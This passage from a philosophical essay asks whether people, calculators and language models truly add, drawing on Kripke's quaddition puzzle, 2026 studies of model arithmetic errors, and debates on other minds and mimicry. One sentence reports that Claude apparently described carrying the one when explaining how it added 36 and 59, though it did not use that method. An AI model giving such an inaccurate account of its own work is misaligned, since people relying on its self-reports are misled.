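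Anyone who accepts this kind of diagnosis for children can't reject it for machines merely because the machine's record is finite. They could object that we know less about which faults to expect in a machine, but researchers have recently begun to identify them.

### What goes wrong in long sums

Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, gave several language models 10,000 additions each, 100 for every length from one digit to 100. All the models that did not run code became much less accurate as the numbers grew. Two faults accounted for 92.4% of the errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 87.9% by Claude Opus 4.1 and 62.9% by GPT-5, all released in 2025.

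One fault was misalignment. A model that moves one number a place to the left might add 555,555 and 123,456 as if the first were 5,555,550, and get 5,679,006 instead of 679,011. The other was a wrong carry in a borderline case, where the model carries when a column adds up to 9 or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. Children who add in columns can make either mistake.

In some models, the errors at borderline columns looked like independent accidents. If the chance of an error at each such column is p, a model will get n of them right with probability (1 − p)^n. With an error rate of 1%, it would get all 15 of 15 borderline columns right about 86% of the time. We would expect this pattern from a method that usually works and occasionally slips, whereas the errors in quaddition begin at a threshold and happen every time.

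Bie and colleagues traced some of the misalignment to the way models receive numbers. GPT-5 receives long numbers in groups of three digits, with any one or two left over at the end, and it was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code did much better than the others, usually by writing a short program. Its remaining errors came from not running a program or miscopying the result. If Hilda sometimes miscopied a total from her calculator, we would not say that she was unable to add.

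*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined the inside of a model while it was making carrying errors. Qwen3-4B was given 10,000 problems, each asking it to add three ten-digit numbers. Language models write their answers from left to right, so the model has to work out each carry before it writes the digits for the columns that produce it. In 123 + 392 + 136, for example, the tens add to 14 and the units to 11. Together they are worth 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 hundreds, so the carry into the hundreds column is 1.

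The researchers concluded that the model estimates this quantity, with some noise, and rounds it down. Errors should then be rare when the true value is 1.51 and common when it is close to a whole number. The model's errors followed this pattern. At the noise level that best fitted the data, a value of 0.98 would produce a wrong digit about a third of the time.

The correct digit was often still present inside the model. In a balanced sample of problems, a simple classifier could read it from the final internal state about 95% of the time. When Wen and colleagues combined the column totals that a classifier read from the model with the true carries, they got the correct digit 96% of the time. The model was therefore adding the columns well and losing accuracy at the carries. They could measure both competence and performance in the model, whereas in a person we usually have to infer the difference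 between them from behaviour.

Other errors suggest that a model is responding to how a sum looks. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), three versions of a model got at least 96.8% of sums right when a carry ran through every column. They got 65.6% to 73.8% right when the digits looked as if they would produce a long run of carries but didn't. Someone who works through the columns should find the second kind of sum no harder, so these models were probably doing something else at least part of the time.

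The evidence that looks most like quaddition comes from Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*. They trained models on sums with a maximum number of digits and then tested them on longer ones:

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Accuracy up to that length | One or two digits longer | Three or four digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
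| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.67% | 15.85% | 0% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.60% | 13.60% | 2.29% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.12% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B with column positions | 20 digits | 91.80% | 72.85% | 34.20% |

SmolLM-135M adds fairly well up to six digits but almost always fails on longer numbers. Barman and colleagues argue that a model that had learned the rule should get worse gradually as the numbers get longer. They acknowledge that their tests require both reading longer numerals and applying the procedure to them. A model might fail because it can't tell which digits belong in the same column.

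The last two rows suggest that this was part of the problem for Qwen3-0.6B. The second version was given information about which column each digit belonged to, but not about how to carry, and it did much better on longer numbers. Both versions had been trained on the same kind of sums, so the examples alone had not determined how either would continue. The same is true of children, who continue a teacher's examples in the usual way partly because of what they bring to the lesson.

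In another test, Barman and colleagues gave a larger model, Qwen3-32B, an explicit procedure for adding and asked it to write down every step. It got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right but followed the procedure correctly in only 24 of those 90. Teachers look for this kind of evidence when they ask pupils to show their working. It shows that a correct answer may come from a faulty attempt at the procedure or from some other method, though that other method could still be a way of adding.

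### The rivals that remain

Mechanisms and mistakes can exclude many hypotheses that a list of correct answers leaves open, but not all the ones that matter to Ross and Kripke:

| Hypothesis | Evidence that could exclude it |
|---|---|
| The answers come from a memorised list | Correct answers to new sums, or a traced procedure |
| The method is faulty, as when a pupil never clears his carry | Sums chosen to bring out the fault |
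| It is quaddition, with a threshold the person or machine can reach | A sum above the threshold, or a mechanism with no part that could detect it |
| It is quaddition, with a threshold too high to reach | No test, and no mechanism unless we assume how to extend it |
| The circuit computes a + b + 1 in the opposite code | Nothing in the circuit itself, though its connections to other things may favour one code |
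| Nothing physical determines which function it is | No finding about the mechanism, unless we first agree that a mechanism can determine a function |

The first three rows separate people from some machines. SmolLM-135M, for example, plainly lacks an ability that Hilda has. But a pocket calculator passes all three, and an engineer can establish this more thoroughly for the calculator than anyone can now for Hilda. If neuroscientists could trace her brain in the same detail, they could rule out the same hypotheses about her. They would still have to explain why the pattern they found was addition and not a function that differs from it only for numbers she could never reach.

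## What grounds we have for thinking that other people add

Most of us are sure that Hilda adds, although nobody has looked inside her head. Her thousand correct sums don't explain why we are surer of her than of a calculator with the same record. In the Bayesian example, the difference came entirely from the starting odds, and anyone who gives Hilda odds of 99 to 1 needs a reason other than her answers.

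### Reasoning from my own case

The traditional reason is an analogy with myself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* quotes a version by the English philosopher John Stuart Mill. He observed that other people have bodies like his and do things that, in his own case, he knew his feelings caused, and he concluded that they have minds too. The same reasoning applies to sums. When I write 125 under 68 + 57, I know that I have added the two numbers. Hilda has a brain like mine and writes 125 under the same sum, so she has probably added them too.

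The usual objection is that this generalises from one case. The radio programme Philosophy Talk compares it to noticing a box of Kleenex on the front seat of one car and concluding that all two hundred cars on the freeway have one.

Sober (2000), in *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds*, replies that the number of cases is not what matters. It would be silly of him to conclude from his own purple bow tie that everyone else has one, but it is sensible to conclude from his own belly button that other people have them, though both inferences start from one case. He compares himself and another person to two urns full of coloured balls. If something links the urns' contents, we may learn a lot about the second from a single ball drawn from the first, but if nothing does, we learn nothing even from a thousand. Sober argues that people's minds are linked by common causes, such as shared ancestors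 or shared teachers.

People inherit brains that can learn arithmetic, but they usually need someone to teach them, so I can't infer from my own adding that a two-year-old adds. The analogy with Hilda therefore relies on our similar schooling as well as our shared ancestry.

Some invented figures show how much a common cause can contribute. Suppose a school is equally likely to teach addition or a variant of quaddition, and each pupil has a 95% chance of learning the function taught and otherwise learns the other. If I discover that I add, the probability that my classmate Hilda adds rises from 50% to 90.5%. If she went to a school that chose independently of mine, the probability stays at 50%. Doing another million sums myself would not change either figure.

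Sober thinks this reasoning arguably doesn't extend to computers. We share no ancestors with them, and the fact that we built them to behave in certain ways doesn't show that they do it by means like ours. We therefore have to judge them on outside evidence, without help from our own case, but he doesn't conclude that they lack minds. Analogy can thus justify more confidence that Hilda adds than that the calculator does, without a double standard, but it provides no evidence that the calculator doesn't add.

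Even this difference may be one of degree, since a neural network that learned from sums people had worked out has, in a loose sense, had some of the same teachers as Hilda. But Sober warns that a known difference in the underlying machinery weakens the inference, and as far as anyone knows, Hilda doesn't add by turning dials the way some language models do.

### Whether I know that I add

All of this assumes that I add, which Kripke's sceptic questioned from the start. Looking inward doesn't obviously help, because a silent "I am adding, not quadding" needs interpreting as much as a spoken one. If I have always meant quaddition by "adding", then in thinking that sentence I am only assuring myself that I quadd. The analogy would still give me some reason to think that Hilda does whatever I do, but no reason to think that what we both do is addition.

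Feser answers, as he did with the barber's pole, that a thought, unlike a sentence, just is its content, so the sceptic cannot separate the two.

Dillard seems to have allowed that thoughts of this kind would settle what I mean now. He objected that I still wouldn't know what I meant yesterday, because my use of the plus sign then fits both addition and quaddition. Feser replies that I remember yesterday's thoughts as well as my behaviour. My memory may be mistaken, but that is a worry about memory in general. This is a good reply if there are such thoughts, since a remembered one would be no more ambiguous than a present one.

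The philosopher Norman Malcolm, following Wittgenstein, criticised the analogy for a different reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought it was a fundamental mistake to suppose that I learn what thoughts and feelings are from my own case. If nobody else could ever check how I used a word for them, whatever seemed right to me would be right, so it would make no sense to call any use correct.

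Whether or not Malcolm was right about feelings such as pain, his point fits arithmetic well. I learned what adding was from a teacher who showed me examples and marked my answers, not by watching myself do it, and some answers that had seemed right to me were wrong. My confidence that I add therefore depends partly on public evidence of the sort I have about Hilda. This makes her case more like mine than the analogy supposes, but it also makes a machine's case more like hers, since I can mark its answers too.

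### Dillard's gulf between thinking and behaviour

Dillard also used the problem of other minds against Ross. Ross holds that adding can't consist in an array of inputs and outputs and isn't a physical process of any kind. But all we observe of Hilda is her body and her behaviour. Dillard concluded that if Ross is right, we can never know what anyone else is thinking, and wrote that Ross's view seems to open "an unbridgeable gulf between thinking and behavior".

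Dillard's objection raises a harder problem than Oerter's point that Hilda's record is finite. The objection would remain even if we had an infinite record and a complete scan of her brain, because on Ross's view neither would amount to her adding.

Feser's main reply in 2017 was that every theory of mind faces this problem. Whether or not thoughts are physical, knowing how someone behaves is different from knowing what she thinks. Dillard had himself suggested that thoughts might be physical even though nobody could deduce them from behaviour and brain activity, so he too must explain how we know what other people think. Feser added that materialists who accept Kripke's doubts are worse off than Ross, because they must deny that there is any fact about what Hilda means, while Ross can say that there is one, even if only she can know it.

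Feser is right that Dillard can't refute Ross in this way. But Ross has a difficulty that a physicalist may avoid. He says that a machine could give all our answers without adding, so he can't conclude from people's answers alone that they add. He also says that nothing physical about a brain amounts to adding, so he can't hope that neuroscience will supply the missing evidence. A physicalist who thinks that adding is a process in the brain can at least hope to find it. It doesn't help Ross here that a thought has no gap between itself and its content. That may reassure me about my own thoughts, but I observe only Hilda's words and figures, which Feser agrees do have such a gap.

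At the end of his article, Dillard accepted a solution from another American philosopher, Paul Ziff. A reader's comment under Feser's post quotes part of it. Ziff points out that gnashing my teeth is not the same as my jaws moving in a certain way, because an electric current applied to the right muscles would produce the same movements without my gnashing my teeth. Feser replies that if Ziff's solution works, it works for Ross as well, so Dillard has answered his own objection.

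We can draw the same distinction between Hilda's writing 125 and her hand's merely moving across the paper. But as the reader who quoted Ziff noticed, saying that someone is gnashing his teeth already credits him with a state of mind. Similarly, saying that Hilda is answering a question already treats her as someone who understood it. And a person who quadds would write her answers just as deliberately as a person who adds. So even if Ziff's distinction helps us recognise that Hilda has a mind, we can't use it to determine which function she means.

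Feser (2020) doesn't think other minds are ultimately a serious problem. In *Other minds and modern philosophy*, he rejects the assumption that we must collect many cases before we can know what a kind of thing is like. As the philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright has argued, physicists sometimes need only one observation if they have set up the right conditions. Each of us is well placed to know what human beings are like, because we are human ourselves. So I can learn from my own case that thought goes with a human body and behaviour as a matter of human nature, and conclude that other people think too.

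This account distinguishes Hilda from a calculator in principle, because she is human and it isn't. But I can infer from human nature only that she is able to think abstractly. To conclude that she is adding, and not reciting a list, I also need to know about her schooling and behavior. Moreover, not being human isn't a reason to think that something can't add, since a mathematician from another planet could add without being human.

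A reader commenting under Feser's post asked how a visitor to an island of humanoid machines would know that they weren't people. The visitor would have the same apparent grounds for crediting them with minds as he has for crediting people with minds. Feser could reply that the visitor would be wrong to take them for human beings. Discovering that mistake would remove one reason for believing that the islanders add, but the visitor would need a further reason to conclude that they don't.

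### The best explanation of what people and machines do

Many philosophers now prefer to treat other minds as an explanation of behaviour, in the way that electrons explain the results of experiments. The philosopher Robert Pargetter compares this explanation with rivals, such as the suggestion that God works other people like puppets, and finds the rivals implausible. David Chalmers, well known for his work on consciousness, calls this argument as good a solution as we are likely to get. Pargetter's version doesn't depend on my own case, so nothing in it restricts the conclusion to human beings.

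Chen, Belkin and colleagues apply much the same reasoning to language models in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, 2026). In a passage that Daily Nous reproduces in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they point out that nobody looks into other people's heads to check that they understand. We judge by what people say and do and how they solve problems. No single test is decisive, but evidence accumulates, and they say the same applies to artificial systems. They conclude that if individual humans have general intelligence, so do current models.

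Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that they also say a model's errors don't disqualify it, since people make errors too. Oerter similarly complains that Ross forgave people's arithmetic mistakes but not machines'.

Chen and colleagues seem to take it for granted that a pocket calculator calculates, since they say it lacks general intelligence "despite superhuman ability at calculations". But *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026), a page of extracts from their article, includes a criticism that bears on quaddition. They object to "hypotheses that retreat before each new success", always predicting failure just beyond current achievements.

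A sceptic who raises the threshold of quaddition after every test retreats in this way. His hypothesis deserves little belief as a prediction of what Hilda or the calculator will answer next, and for the same reason in both cases. Ross's view, by contrast, doesn't predict that the calculator will ever give a wrong answer, so no number of correct answers could force him to retreat.

In a comment on the Daily Nous post, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that an inference to the best explanation should use everything we know. We can usually recognise fruit in a shop at a glance, but a glance would no longer be enough if we learned that many people had been making convincing imitations and that some might be on the shelf. Likewise, Maudlin thinks it matters that a person has a human brain and isn't cheating with a phone, and that engineers built a computer to behave as it does. He says that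 taking account of these facts is careful reasoning, not a bias against machines.

His example of correct behaviour without intelligence is a look-up table that holds a reply to every possible question. A table of all the sums of two numbers with up to 100 digits would need about 10^200 entries, and the visible universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. So a machine that reliably adds such numbers must have some other method. Maudlin regards the size of the table as beside the point, because he uses it to show that intelligent-looking behaviour doesn't require intelligence. He is right about what is possible in principle, but the size matters a great deal when we want the best explanation of what an actual machine does.

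Feser answered Chen and colleagues more bluntly in Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*. He compared AI to the stage magicians Penn and Teller. We know that they aren't doing real magic, however impressive the trick, because sleight of hand is not a method that could produce it. Computers, he argues, respond only to the physical properties of symbols and not to their meanings, and their designers exploit the fact that certain marks usually go with certain meanings. He therefore denies that believers and sceptics are offering rival explanations of the same evidence. He thinks it follows from how the machines work that they only simulate intelligence.

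The comparison is less convincing for adding than for magic. Working from right to left and carrying the one is a way of adding, and many calculators do something very similar, whereas palming a coin is not a way of making it vanish. Feser has to explain why this procedure is adding when Hilda does it and a trick when a calculator does. He says that the calculator responds only to physical properties. But nerve cells also respond only to the physical and chemical properties of the signals that reach them. If this shows that the calculator is simulating, it shows the same about Hilda, unless there is more to her than her body. So Feser's reply depends on Ross's argument, or another like it, that there is more to her.

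### When a copy is weaker evidence

Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, give a more limited reason for treating some machines differently. They define mimicry in terms of a model (such as the monarch butterfly), a mimic (the viceroy butterfly) and a receiver (a predator). Predators avoid monarchs because the monarch's markings indicate that it is toxic. Viceroys evolved similar markings because predators react to the resemblance, so a viceroy's markings are not good evidence that it is toxic, although it may be.

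Behaving like someone else isn't enough to make something a mimic. If I cross a stream by following you from stone to stone, I imitate you to keep my feet dry, and my imitation isn't aimed at any receiver. A toy that says "hello" when a child switches it on is a mimic, because its makers gave it that sound for a child who recognises it as a greeting.

Schwitzgebel and Pober think we should by default regard aliens who behave in sophisticated ways as conscious, because it would be strange luck if we were almost the only beings in the universe who behaved that way and were conscious. We shouldn't make the same assumption about a robot if its designers copied the signs of consciousness from us to produce an effect on an audience. The robot might still be conscious, but its behaviour is weaker evidence of consciousness than the same behaviour would be in an alien.

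The part about copied signs carries over to adding, because it concerns what behaviour indicates and doesn't depend on any theory of consciousness. We can ask why each thing does what it does:

| | What we observe | What it normally indicates | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viceroy butterfly | Markings like a monarch's | Toxicity | Predators avoid butterflies that look like monarchs |
| Talking toy | The sound "hello" | An intention to greet | Children recognise it as a greeting |
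| Pocket calculator | 125 for 68 + 57 | That someone has added | Users want the correct sum |
| Language model trained only to match text | 125 for 68 + 57 | That someone has added | People's texts usually continue this way |

By this test, a pocket calculator isn't a mimic, because its designers wanted it to display the right answer, whether or not the answer looked like something a person would write. Schwitzgebel and Pober mention calculators as parts of some AI systems that have "representational rather than mimicry functions".

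They do regard language models as mimics at their core, because pretraining rewards a model only for matching human text. If the texts had been different, they say, the model's responses would have been different even if the world were the same. Suppose every text had contained "68 + 57 = 5". A model trained only to match those texts would write 5, whereas a properly designed calculator would still display 125. They also say the responses would be the same if the world had been different but the texts had not. We can't test this with arithmetic, because 68 + 57 could not have been anything other than 125.

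Developers can then reward a model for correct answers, which Schwitzgebel and Pober say makes it less of a pure mimic. A network that learns only from correct sums, so that it can get new ones right, is even less of one. It copies its examples, but more in the way that I follow you across the stream.

Even a pure mimic might add. Schwitzgebel and Pober imagine a case in which the easiest way for a butterfly to get the monarch's colours is to produce a toxin, so that a mimic of the monarch would also be toxic. Similarly, a model that has to predict the answer to a sum nobody has written before may do best by learning to add. Schwitzgebel and Pober say that to show a mimic really has the feature it imitates, we need direct evidence of the feature or an argument that the behaviour requires it. Researchers who traced how language models combine two numbers have begun to provide direct evidence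 of adding in the everyday sense. This would not satisfy Ross, who thinks that adding requires understanding.

People can be mimics too. A boy who copies his neighbour's answers so that the teacher will think he can add fits the definition as well as the toy does. We usually trust a pupil's answers because we believe he had no reason or opportunity to copy, and we may know the opposite about a particular machine. But mimicry doesn't distinguish people from machines in principle, since either can work out answers or produce them for the sake of resemblance.

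Schwitzgebel and Pober reject what they call the Parity Principle, which would apply the same tests of consciousness to aliens and robots whatever their history. The parity principle about adding is weaker, because it requires equal treatment only for evidence of the same kind. How something came to exist is another kind of evidence, so we can accept the principle about adding and still agree with Schwitzgebel and Pober.

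*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) argues that if a machine matched a person on every empirical measure, we could not consistently use those measures to credit one with consciousness and not the other. That is correct, and it parallels Oerter's argument about identical data. But we can also investigate how the machine was made, and someone who relies on that history is using more than the measures the two share.

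The argument from luck also offers some support for Hilda. It would be strange if I had learned addition while the other eight billion people had learned some variant of quaddition. But this suggests only that other people and I do the same thing. If Kripke's sceptic is right that I don't know whether I add, I am equally unsure whether they do.

### Explaining, correcting and using a new notation

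We know Hilda by much more than lists of sums. She can explain why a method works, teach it to a child and find the slip in somebody else's working. Some of this is better evidence than further correct answers would be, because she can make general claims. An adder will agree, for example, that it never matters how we group three numbers when we add them. With quaddition it does matter:

(50 quus 10) quus 3 = 60 quus 3 = 5

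50 quus (10 quus 3) = 50 quus 13 = 63

The same thing happens with any higher threshold. So if Hilda says that grouping never matters, however large the numbers, her remark conflicts with all these versions of quaddition, whereas each correct sum rules out only some of them. The sceptic can still reply that by "never" she means "never below a billion". But he then has to reinterpret her general remarks as well as her plus sign, and keep his interpretations consistent with everything else she says.

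We could also invent a notation. Suppose we tell Hilda that we will write every number backwards, so that 68 becomes 86 and 57 becomes 75, and ask her for 86 + 75. If she writes 521, where a pocket calculator would display 161, she has shown that she can separate the numbers from the figures that usually stand for them.

No pocket calculator can explain or teach, but some other machines can do much more than display sums. Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* quotes Chen and colleagues' summary of what language models had achieved by February 2026. The achievements include a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants have to prove their answers to new problems, and proving theorems with leading mathematicians. A proof often covers infinitely many cases, so these models produce the kind of general reasoning that counts in Hilda's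 favour.

The worry about mimicry applies more to a model's explanations than to its sums. People have written many explanations of how to carry the one, and a model can reproduce them without using the method, as Claude apparently did when it described how it had added 36 and 59. The worry is weaker when a model proves something that nobody had proved before, because there was no existing proof to copy. Someone can also check each step, and a step isn't valid just because it resembles one in an earlier proof.

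Models also do well at one task and badly at a related one more often than we expect people to. Qwen3-32B, for example, got most of its five-digit sums right but usually failed to follow the procedure it was given. If Hilda explained carrying clearly, we would expect her to be able to carry. We should be slower to make that inference about a model until we have tested both abilities.

This is a difference of degree, and people don't always show the full range of abilities either. A man who has lost his speech after a stroke may still work down a column of figures on paper, though he can no longer explain what he is doing. We would still believe that he adds, partly because he gets new sums right and partly because we remember him explaining the method to his children. A new machine that gave the same answers but couldn't explain them would have no such past.
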